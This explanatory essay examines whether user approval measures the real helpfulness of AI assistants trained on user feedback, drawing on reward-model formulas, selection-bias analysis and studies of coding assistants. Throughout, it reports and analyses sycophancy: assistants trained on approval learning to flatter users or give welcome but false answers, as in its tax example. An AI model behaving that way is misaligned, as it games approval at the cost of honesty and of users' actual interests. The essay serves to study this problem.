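# Whether User Approval Measures Helpfulness in AI Assistants Trained on Their Users' Feedback

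## Approval, helpfulness and the three claims that link them

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. The companies that run assistants record whether users press a thumbs-up button, keep the code the assistant wrote, or come back the next day. An approval signal, A for short, is any user response that a company counts as favourable. Companies use A to compare versions of an assistant, and some also retrain the assistant to raise A.

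Users mostly want an assistant to help them get a result, such as a tax return that the authorities accept, a program that runs or a letter that gets an answer. Task help (H) is how much better the user's result is with the assistant than it would have been without it. A company can record user approval (A) within seconds but seldom sees H, so it uses A as a proxy, a quantity measured or optimised in place of the one that matters. People began to question publicly how good a proxy A is in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

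### Training on a score

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a given passage. The company then trains it on example replies from people or existing models, and afterwards uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which the model receives a prompt and writes replies, each reply is scored, and an update to the model makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process changes the policy, which is the assistant's rule for choosing replies. For each conversation x, a policy π assigns a probability to every possible reply y.

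Training runs through more replies than people could rate by hand. In a project at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran about 10,000 updates in batches of 128, and at each prompt the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. So companies first build a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating a person would give. Its prediction then serves as the score. In the usual recipe, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe, crowd-workers see several replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A common way to turn such choices into a score r is the Bradley–Terry formula:

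P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reply that scores one point above its rival wins about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

which is the average score minus a penalty. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀, and the constant β sets how much that distance costs. H appears in neither formula. It can enter only through the ratings, so a good deal depends on who gives them.

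### Annotators, users and the signals they leave

Paid annotators follow written guidelines and typically compare two replies to one prompt. Han and colleagues object that annotators may not resemble the product's users, whose goals and circumstances vary far more than a guideline allows for, so the team trained on users' reactions instead. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply and choose a heart, and about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. The team labelled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not, and raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent in a training set of a million examples. They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and the conversation before it.

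The two kinds of rating carry different information. An annotator ranks two replies but has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. A user knows what they wanted, but their heart applies to a single reply, without a comparison. The label 0 also covers both annoyed users and contented users who never press buttons.

Some approval signals are explicit, in that the user means them as a verdict:

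- a thumbs-up or thumbs-down;
- an emoji reaction, such as Meta's heart;
- a choice between two replies that the company shows side by side.

Others are implicit, and the company infers the verdict from ordinary use:

- edits that stay in the user's document or code;
- the tone of the user's next message;
- whether the user carries on with the conversation;
- a return visit the next day or the next week.

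Companies often read these signals in an A/B test, an experiment that compares two versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. Because assignment is random, a difference in approval larger than sampling noise must come from the versions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report such a test at Cursor, which makes a code editor, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. After the coding model was trained on user responses, its edits persisted in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Randomisation shows that the new version caused the change in approval (A), but it doesn't show that A measures helpfulness (H), since a programmer may keep a faulty edit for weeks before anyone notices.

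Companies also check one approval signal against another. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This is decent evidence that hearts predict return visits. But a return visit is itself an approval signal, and people return out of habit or loneliness as well as because they got something done. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but nobody can draw that distinction from a log of visits without a separate measure of benefit.

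### What counts as help

Take one user and one task. Write Y₁ for the user's result with the assistant, and Y₀ for the result the same user would have reached without it, by searching the web, asking a colleague or giving up. Then

H = Y₁ − Y₀

The unit depends on the task and might be dollars of tax, hours of work, or the number of tests a program passes. H is zero when the assistant gives a fine answer that the user would have found anyway, and negative when the user would have done better alone. Nobody can observe H for a single user, because only one of the two results happens, so researchers estimate averages over many users. Comparing two versions of an assistant is easier, because for the same users and tasks Y₀ is the same under both and drops out of the difference. A company that knows the average result under each version therefore knows which one helps more, even if it doesn't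 know whether either one helps.

The formula leaves open what makes one result better than another, and here people disagree.

One position is that users should judge what is helpful, because they know their own goals and live with the consequences of their decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, accordingly aims to maximise users' autonomy. It allows an assistant to push back politely on a request that seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends an assistant that helps a person make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best. This position reflects a worry about who would replace the user as judge. OpenAI concedes that what "helpful" means is a matter of values, and if users do not supply those values,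 the company's staff will.

On the other view, help is what the user would endorse after seeing the result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character it intends for its models, denies that helpfulness means "pleasing the user" and accepts a user's reliance on the assistant only where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their programming may not endorse having the assistant write it for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that a platform can learn which emotional states keep people engaged, and so can help produce the preferences it then satisfies. Satisfying such a preference does not prove that the person is better off.

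*RLHS* (2025) applies the second view by collecting ratings in hindsight, after a simulation has shown the rater the reply's consequences. In its experiments, ordinary training on immediate feedback produced higher immediate satisfaction, while training on hindsight feedback produced higher ratings in hindsight and higher true utility. But hindsight can also mislead, because sound advice sometimes turns out badly and a user may then wrongly reject it. And when a company has to guess what a user would endorse, it can easily substitute its own opinion for the user's.

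The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Askell and colleagues also want users treated as adults who can determine what is good for them. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes one principle under which models should give frank assessments "even when they are unwelcome" and then respect the user's choice. Both positions leave the goals to the user, and neither requires treating a button press as the final judgement of a reply. A thumbs-up given half a minute after a reply is largely a forecast of how the reply will work out, and it can be wrong by the user's own standards. The two positions will usually agree about what is helpful in tax, code or medicine, but they disagree over companionship and casual talk, where enjoyment may be the only result. In those conversations, approval might come close to measuring helpfulness if the user's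 present judgement is what counts, but might not if what counts is how the user looks back on a year of them.

### Three claims

People who say that approval measures helpfulness may mean any of three things.

1. The reply claim: among the replies of one fixed assistant, those with better ratings help more on average. In symbols, E[H | A = 1] > E[H | A = 0] under a single policy π.
2. The version claim: if one version of an assistant gets more approval than the version before it, it also helps more.
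3. The training claim: training an assistant to raise A raises its average H.

The reply claim is the easiest to support, since it needs only ratings and results from one assistant. The version claim needs results from users of at least two versions, preferably in an A/B test. The training claim needs a comparison of results before and after training on approval.

Jackson and colleagues state the training claim as a conditional, saying that if the reward captures what users want, then raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". That is true, but it doesn't show that the reward captures what users want. They are optimistic because real users are trying to get things done and are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing when users notice the failure while the company is still collecting their feedback.

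Approval may not track helpfulness in tax advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant answers 100 questions about deductions. In 80 cases the user is entitled to the deduction. In the other 20 the right answer is no, which the user would rather not hear. A clear "yes" to one of the 80 finds the user $100 that she would have missed, and a vague reply changes nothing. Wrongly claiming a deduction costs her $300 in penalties. Without the assistant, she would make that mistake one time in three, for an average loss of $100, so a correct "no" has a helpfulness (H) of +$100 and a false "yes" has an H of −$200. Users press thumbs-up on half of the replies that give good news, true or false, and on a tenth of the rest.

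| Reply | H | Share with thumbs-up | Number before training | Number after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct "yes" | +$100 | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Vague reply | $0 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| Correct "no" | +$100 | 10% | 20 | 0 |
| False "yes" | −$200 | 50% | 0 | 20 |

Before training, the reply claim holds, since the 34 replies with a thumbs-up have an average H of $94 and the other 66 have an average of $73. Training on thumbs-up then improves half of the vague replies by making them clear, but it also turns every correct "no" into a false "yes", because good news is five times as likely to earn a thumbs-up. Approval rises from 34 to 46 in a hundred while average H falls from $80 to $30, so the training claim fails, as does the version claim for this pair of versions. The reply claim still holds in the new logs, where average H is $33 for replies with a thumbs-up and $28 for the others.

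The correlation in the old logs was real, but it held for the replies the assistant was giving at the time, none of which was a false "yes". Whether training helps overall also depends on the mix of questions. Training gains $100 on each of the 10 replies it makes clear and loses $300 on each "no" it reverses, so it would do more good than harm if it reversed three or fewer. A company cannot tell from A alone whether it has stayed within that limit.

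Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowd-workers had compared. They found that, other things equal, raters favoured both truthful replies and replies that matched the user's own views, and that agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of the raters' choice. The Meta project shows a pattern like the one in the tax example. Han and colleagues found that scores for hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, but when they gave hearts a small weight in training, the helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent, and with three times that weight it fell by 16 per cent. The helpfulness score predicts annotators' preferences, so the fall does not measure H. Some of the fall may also be dilution, because devoting more of the training to hearts leaves less for everything else.

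## Who gives a rating, when, and what they can see

In the tax example, approval misled the company because training had changed the assistant's replies. Approval can also mislead a company that reads users' ratings but never trains on them. Most users never rate a reply. Those who do usually rate it before they know how things turned out, and they often can't see the part of the reply that matters.

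### Few users rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports on 372 developers who used a coding assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent). At Meta AI, the rate for hearts was 0.1 per cent.

A small sample can represent a population only if it is chosen at random, and raters choose themselves. Satisfied users have little reason to give feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of user messages, and they explain that users often end the conversation once they have what they want. Implicit signals can miss satisfied users too. The Cider Chat researchers also inferred developers' moods from their follow-up messages, which let them assess about two thirds of conversations. The rest had only one user message, so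 they would include any developer who got the right answer at once and left.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 700 are good. Users rate 1 per cent of the good replies and 3 per cent of the bad ones, always honestly. The company receives 7 favourable ratings and 9 unfavourable ones, so 44 per cent of its ratings are favourable even though 70 per cent of the replies are good. Collecting more ratings would make the 44 per cent more precise without bringing it closer to 70.

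In general, let q be the share of good replies, r₊ the rate at which users rate good replies and r₋ the rate at which they rate bad ones. The favourable share S among the ratings then satisfies

S / (1 − S) = [q / (1 − q)] · (r₊ / r₋)

The odds of a favourable rating are the true odds of a good reply multiplied by r₊/r₋. In the example, the true odds are 7 to 3 and r₊/r₋ is one third, so the odds of a favourable rating are 7 to 9.

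If r₊/r₋ is the same for two versions of an assistant, the version with better replies also has the higher favourable share, so the version claim can hold despite a large bias. The claim can fail when the new version changes who rates. Suppose the new version ends each reply with "If this helped, a thumbs-up lets us know". Users now rate 3 per cent of the good replies and still rate 3 per cent of the bad ones. The company receives 21 favourable ratings out of 30, so the favourable share rises from 44 to 70 per cent although the replies are no better. If the company corrected for the bias using the old ratio, it would conclude that the share of good replies had risen from 70 to 87.5 per cent.

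An A/B test would show the same rise, because random assignment only makes the two groups of users alike before they read the replies, and they decide whether to rate afterwards. In this case, the raw counts are a clue that the replies did not improve. There are still 9 thumbs-downs per thousand replies, and a real improvement to 87.5 per cent would have cut them to about 4. That clue would disappear if a closing line also discouraged people from complaining.

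A change in feedback over time may reflect a change in who gives it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied feedback that users of Anthropic's Claude had submitted over about a year. A growing share came from conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or decisions, but the researchers could not rule out that the mix of users sending feedback had changed.

### Correcting for who rates

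Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to recover the quality of all replies from the few that users rate. Their method uses four variables for each interaction i:

- Yᵢ is 1 if a person would find the reply satisfactory and 0 if not;
- Rᵢ is 1 if the user rated the reply;
- Fᵢ is the direction of the rating, where there is one;
- cᵢ is the topic, which software assigns by grouping prompts with similar meanings.

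They want Q, the average of Y over all interactions. The raw favourable share gives the average of Y among rated interactions only. To get from one to the other, the basic form of the method assumes that

P(R | Y, c) = P(R | c)

This means that within a topic, a good reply is as likely to get a rating as a bad one. The favourable share among a topic's ratings then equals q_c, the true share of good replies on that topic, and

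Q = Σ π_c · q_c

where π_c is the topic's share of all interactions. The company can count π_c without any ratings.

This example has 10,000 replies, again with 70 per cent good. Of these, 8,000 are about code, with 80 per cent good, and 2,000 are about health, with 30 per cent good. Users rate 0.5 per cent of the code replies and 2 per cent of the health replies, regardless of quality. That makes 40 ratings on each topic, 32 of them favourable for code and 12 for health, so the raw share of favourable ratings is 44 out of 80, or 55 per cent. Weighting each topic's favourable share by its proportion of all replies gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the true share of good replies.

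The method fails when annoyed users rate more often than contented ones within a topic. If the 1,000 replies in the earlier example were all on one topic, there would be nothing to reweight and the estimate would stay at 44 per cent. The company has two counts, 7 up and 9 down, but three unknowns: q, r₊ and r₋. The counts fit equally well if 70 per cent of replies are good and dissatisfied users rate three times as often as satisfied ones, if 44 per cent are good and everyone rates 1.6 per cent of the time, or if 90 per cent are good and users rate 9 per cent of the bad replies and just under 0.8 per cent of the good ones.

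Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add outside information about rating habits as a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value is before they see the data. Their prior centres on satisfied users rating 7 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users rating 2.5 times as often. They put no comparable prior on quality.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public set of replies that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as good. By that standard 62.5 per cent of the replies were good. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated honestly but at different rates. With dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to rate within a topic, the raw share was 26 per cent. Reweighting by topic raised the estimate to 36 per cent, and adding the prior raised it to 55. They repeated the test with milder and stronger differences between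 satisfied and dissatisfied users, and measured each estimate's error in percentage points:

| Dissatisfied users at most this many times as likely to rate | Raw share | Reweighted by topic | With the prior on rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the assumption holds) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

Reweighting by topic is almost exact when the assumption holds and is off by a third of the scale when it fails badly. Its 95 per cent interval, the range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100, does not reveal the error. In 50 repeats of the ten-to-one setting, the interval was typically 6 points wide and never contained the true value. With the prior, the interval contained the true value in all 50 repeats but was typically 40 points wide. That width reflects the real uncertainty, but it is of little use to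 a company deciding between two versions that differ by a few points.

The prior also matched the simulation well. The simulated rates for satisfied users were spread evenly from 2 to 12 per cent, so their average was 7, exactly where the prior was centred. A real company has to find the figure some other way. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest working it out from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, assuming that about half of all replies are good. With 7 up and 9 down, this method puts r₊ at 1.4 per cent and r₋ at 1.8 per cent. Combined with the counts, these rates imply that half the replies are good, which is what the company assumed in the first place. Morandi and Viswanathan reply, fairly, that the prior is wide enough to allow for a wrong guess, but the guess still sets the centre of the estimate.

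They also expect the prior to carry over from one model version to the next as long as the rating buttons stay the same. The closing line in the earlier example is a counterexample, because the assistant's words change who presses the same buttons. It is safer to check the estimate, as they suggest, against a small set of replies whose quality people have judged, provided the company picks that set at random.

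### When everyone gives a rating

A company could avoid the selection problem by asking all users, or a random sample, for a rating. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*. They paid crowd-workers to chat for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six assistants, assigned at random. A program running on GPT-4o then interviewed each worker about whether the assistant had understood them, met their needs and seemed credible. It also asked for their general thoughts and a rating from 1 to 5. Another language model scored the conversational answers as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good). The researchers kept 1,206 sessions after removing incomplete and careless ones.

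The average rating was 4.58 on a scale of 1 to 5, about 90 per cent of the way up, while people's general remarks averaged 1.97 on a scale of 1 to 3, just under halfway. Ratings correlated only weakly with the views people had expressed, and the assistants ranked differently on the two measures. Llama had the highest average rating but the second-lowest score for general remarks.

The correlation is probably weak partly because nearly all the ratings were 5, so they barely varied. An interviewer who asks what could be better will also hear complaints that a user would not have thought of alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider their interview scores too coarse to rank the assistants. Still, the assistants scored lower for meeting needs (2.29) than for understanding the request (2.60), and a single rating out of 5 would not have shown that difference. The workers were also paid to chat about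 topics they chose on the spot, and many of them therefore had no result that could later turn out well or badly.

### Ratings come before results

Even if every user rated the assistant, the ratings would come too early if users didn't learn the result until the next month. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much knowing the result matters. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, facts and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants changed their minds.

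In the first experiment, with 123 students, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the second, with 128 students, they did not. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to learn the answers or not, and some of them received only a one-line hint in place of a discussion. For the last question, the researchers chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always arguing for a falsehood. Among the participants who had discussions, these shares ended up adopting the model's answer to the last question:

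| Experiment | Participants learned the answers | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who learned the answers trusted the reliable model more. Those who did not learn them followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the last row is small enough to be chance.)

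The closest thing to an approval signal in these experiments is the final survey, which asked participants how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in real life, on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants had learned the answers, the model that was always wrong scored 2.5 and the one that was always right scored 4.1. When they had not, the scores were 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that could be chance. Participants in the second experiment did think the always-wrong model made more mistakes, but they didn't act on it.

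Everyday users might do better than these participants, because Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible, forbade participants to look anything up, and picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Participants also resisted false claims better when they were more confident in their own answers. Across all four experiments, the model's advantage when arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point with participants who were 50 per cent confident and about 17 points with those who were 90 per cent confident.

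People judge an answer best when they already know a good deal about the question, but that is often when the assistant adds least to what they could have done alone. This is a problem for using approval to measure helpfulness (H). There are exceptions, because some work is much easier to check than to do. A programmer who could not have written a function can still run it and see whether it works. But a person asking about a diet or a career move usually has no such test, and by the time they see a result, many other things will have affected it.

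There are signs of the same problem outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of these problems had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Most of them probably did not end in regret, and the researchers measured risk rather than harm, so the comparison can't show how often users approve of something they later regret. It does show that the company could not have learned of the risk in these conversations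 from users' ratings.

Companies could get better-informed ratings by asking for them later, as *RLHS* did in simulation. But they would reach fewer people and miss users who have left the product, perhaps because the advice turned out badly, so the selection problem would return.

### Users can't see everything

Waiting to rate a reply doesn't help if the user never finds out what the assistant did. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example from database code. A correct reply contains a command that deletes all inactive accounts. The faulty version omits the inactivity condition, so the command deletes every account. The two replies look equally competent to someone who can't read the code.

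Let o(y) be the part of a reply y that the user can observe and understand. If o(y₁) = o(y₂), users will on average give the two replies the same rating, however much they differ in H. The user in the database example will soon discover the mistake, but the user who gets a vague reply in the tax example may never learn that she missed a $100 deduction. Similarly, a programmer may never learn that a piece of code leaked customers' data.

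Even raters with relevant expertise can struggle to judge a reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, check corrected replies, but the annotators could not be certain that the corrections had introduced no new errors. Comparing two long replies in full was so difficult that the researchers did not collect human judgements for that part of their study.

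When people can't check the content, they may go by what they can see. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was more strongly linked to persuasion than any other tactic the model used. The link remained when they looked only at the model's opening message, which makes it less likely that the model was just flattering people who had already agreed. But they did not vary flattery at random, so they can't establish that it caused the agreement.

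Companies can show users more of how the assistant reached its answer, but it is unclear whether this makes ratings a better measure of helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 displayed its reasoning, and in interviews by Liu, Wang and colleagues, some people liked being able to follow it while others wanted to switch it off. The model received the lowest average rating of the six.

### What users know that a language-model judge misses

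Given all these faults, a company might prefer to replace users with a language-model judge, which reads two replies and picks the better one. A judge can assess every reply without relying on users to volunteer ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave this idea some support in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, arguing that user feedback is a noisy signal to learn from. In the paper's experiment, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe it, a large model rewrote replies either with the user's feedback or from scratch, and a reward model preferred the replies written from scratch.

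Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the reward model was at fault. To test this on replies with known errors, they took 500 difficult prompts, mostly on code and mathematics, with replies from OpenAI's o3 model. They had a large model write four faulty versions of each reply, 2,000 in all, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. The same model wrote the feedback a user might give. That model and a smaller one then tried to repair each faulty reply with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

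Feedback helped in every setting. The large model fixed 95.6 per cent of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without it, while the small model fixed 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it. The large model resolved 89 per cent of the real complaints with feedback and 70 per cent without it, while the small model resolved 53 per cent with feedback and 26 per cent without it.

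The researchers then gave a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only those pairs in which the repair with feedback solved the problem and the repair without it did not. The judge could also declare a tie, so guessing would not necessarily score 50 per cent. For planted errors, it chose the successful repair in 54.6 per cent of the large model's pairs and 80.9 per cent of the small model's. For real complaints, the figures were 34 and 54 per cent. Judges did worse on errors they could not fix themselves. As judge, the large model was right 87.7 per cent of the time on errors it could repair unaided and 72.2 per cent of the time on errors it could repair only with feedback.

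This is a strong argument for listening to users. A user who has run the code knows that it crashed, while a judge who has only read it has to work that out. The design may understate what users know. Before testing the real complaints, the researchers removed about half of them because they applied only to the person complaining, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan. That makes sense when the aim is to improve replies for everyone, but H concerns one user's result, so those complaints are relevant to it.

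The case is weaker for real complaints than for planted errors, because nobody knew the right answer. A language model decided whether each repair had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It also judged success by the complaint, so a repair that followed a mistaken complaint could count as a success. The title's claim that language models can't detect the signal goes too far for the planted errors. When the judge saw an original reply next to its faulty copy, it chose the original at least 96 per cent of the time. It could recognise these errors when little else differed between the replies, but missed them when the repairs also changed the style and layout.

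The feedback in these experiments also gave the model much more information than a button press does. When the simulated user said only that the reply was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, the large model's success rate rose from 86.3 to 89.7 per cent and the small model's from 49.2 to 59.5 per cent. Those simulated users were always right, unlike the taxpayer who gives a thumbs-down to a correct "no". The researchers had removed positive feedback because it gives a model nothing to repair, so the experiments did not test the thumbs-up.

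## Studies that measured both approval and results

To test the reply claim, researchers need to know both what the user thought of a piece of help and how it turned out by a measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Few studies record both. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. None of those experiments measured how people perceive a sycophantic reply, although sycophancy is by definition an attempt to please someone.

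Researchers have collected both measures for programming, school mathematics, personal advice and everyday conversations with Claude. Most of these studies compare one assistant with another, or with no assistant, so they bear on the reply claim only indirectly. A little notation helps to see what they can establish. Let Ĥ be a user's own estimate of how much an assistant helped, and b the error in that estimate, so that

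Ĥ = H + b

For two assistants, 1 and 2,

Ĥ₂ − Ĥ₁ = (H₂ − H₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

If users overrate both assistants equally, their errors cancel (b₂ − b₁ = 0) and they still rank the two correctly. But they can be wrong about whether either assistant is better than working alone, because nothing cancels the error in that comparison.

### Programming

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude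 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

The outcome was the change in completion time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

A negative S means that AI made the work faster. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. S is e^β − 1. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34 per cent, and the regression reduced the estimate to 19 per cent.

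The developers predicted before starting that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and estimated after finishing that it had cut it by 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80.

The developers probably misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI. They logged their hours, and on tasks that also had screen recordings, the slowdown was 24 per cent according to the logs and 25 per cent according to the recordings. A developer who has spent 119 minutes on a task, and thinks AI saved a fifth of the time, must believe that the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes. The developers could observe their result with the assistant (Y₁) but had to imagine the one without it (Y₀).

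They estimated time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so they could tell a long task from a short one. Outsiders misjudged the effect of AI even more, with economists predicting a time saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

One possible explanation is that people carried over an impression from other kinds of work. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which programmers worked 21 and 56 per cent faster with AI on small, self-contained tasks. Someone who thinks AI saves a fifth of the time may be right about tasks like those but wrong about a familiar project with a million lines of code. In the trial, the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers had done most often, though the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

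After the trial, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor. A company would count that as approval, though it may rest on the developers' mistaken belief about how fast they worked. They may still have had good reason to like the tool, because some said that working with AI took less effort, which completion times don't measure. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many would have kept using it because of the mistake alone.

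Developers in the trial also each gave one overall estimate at the end, so the results don't show whether AI did better on the tasks where they thought it had helped most. The reply claim is about that comparison between tasks, so it could be true even though the average estimate had the wrong sign.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

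| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Members of that group who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the developers who returned, the central estimate is now a time saving of 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that the original group wrongly believed they had saved a few months earlier. If that estimate is right, the same belief would be roughly accurate for the newer tools, though it was badly wrong about the previous generation. But both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

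The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 90 per cent on the other two, or 22 per cent overall. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 5 per cent. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. The figures are also harder to interpret because some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and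 one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR's second experiment had a different selection problem from thumbs-up buttons, where the quality of a reply affects who gives an opinion. Some developers who were enthusiastic about AI stayed away, which limited the results the researchers could measure. These developers may have been right about their own work, and METR's interviews suggest that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. But METR also warns that such self-reports were unreliable in the first trial, and the second could not check the reports of the enthusiasts who stayed away, which most needed checking.

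An older experiment compared several assistants, so we can use it to test how well users rank them. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model. The rest used one of seven models, either as autocomplete, which suggests code while the user types, or in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

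The researchers recorded how often participants accepted an autocomplete suggestion, how often they copied code from a chat reply, and how helpful they rated the assistant on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. For the three kinds of model that came in both forms, the results were as follows:

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating |
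|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, smaller | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama, larger | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 comes first on every measure, so ranking the models by approval would have correctly identified the fastest of the three but put the other two in the wrong order. Mozannar and colleagues have fairly weak evidence for their conclusion that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. The differences between the two CodeLlama models in acceptance and copying could be due to chance. Of the time savings in the table, only GPT-3.5's is statistically significant.

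The comparison of chat users is firmer. They finished tasks 22.8 per cent faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 38.7), yet they copied from its replies no more often, so approval at least did not reflect a real difference. Participants complained that the larger model was slow, and its chat replies did take about ten seconds, twice as long as the others, but the delay had no significant effect on performance. Participants also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they worked about equally fast with both, which suggests that the error b depends on an assistant's form as well as its quality.

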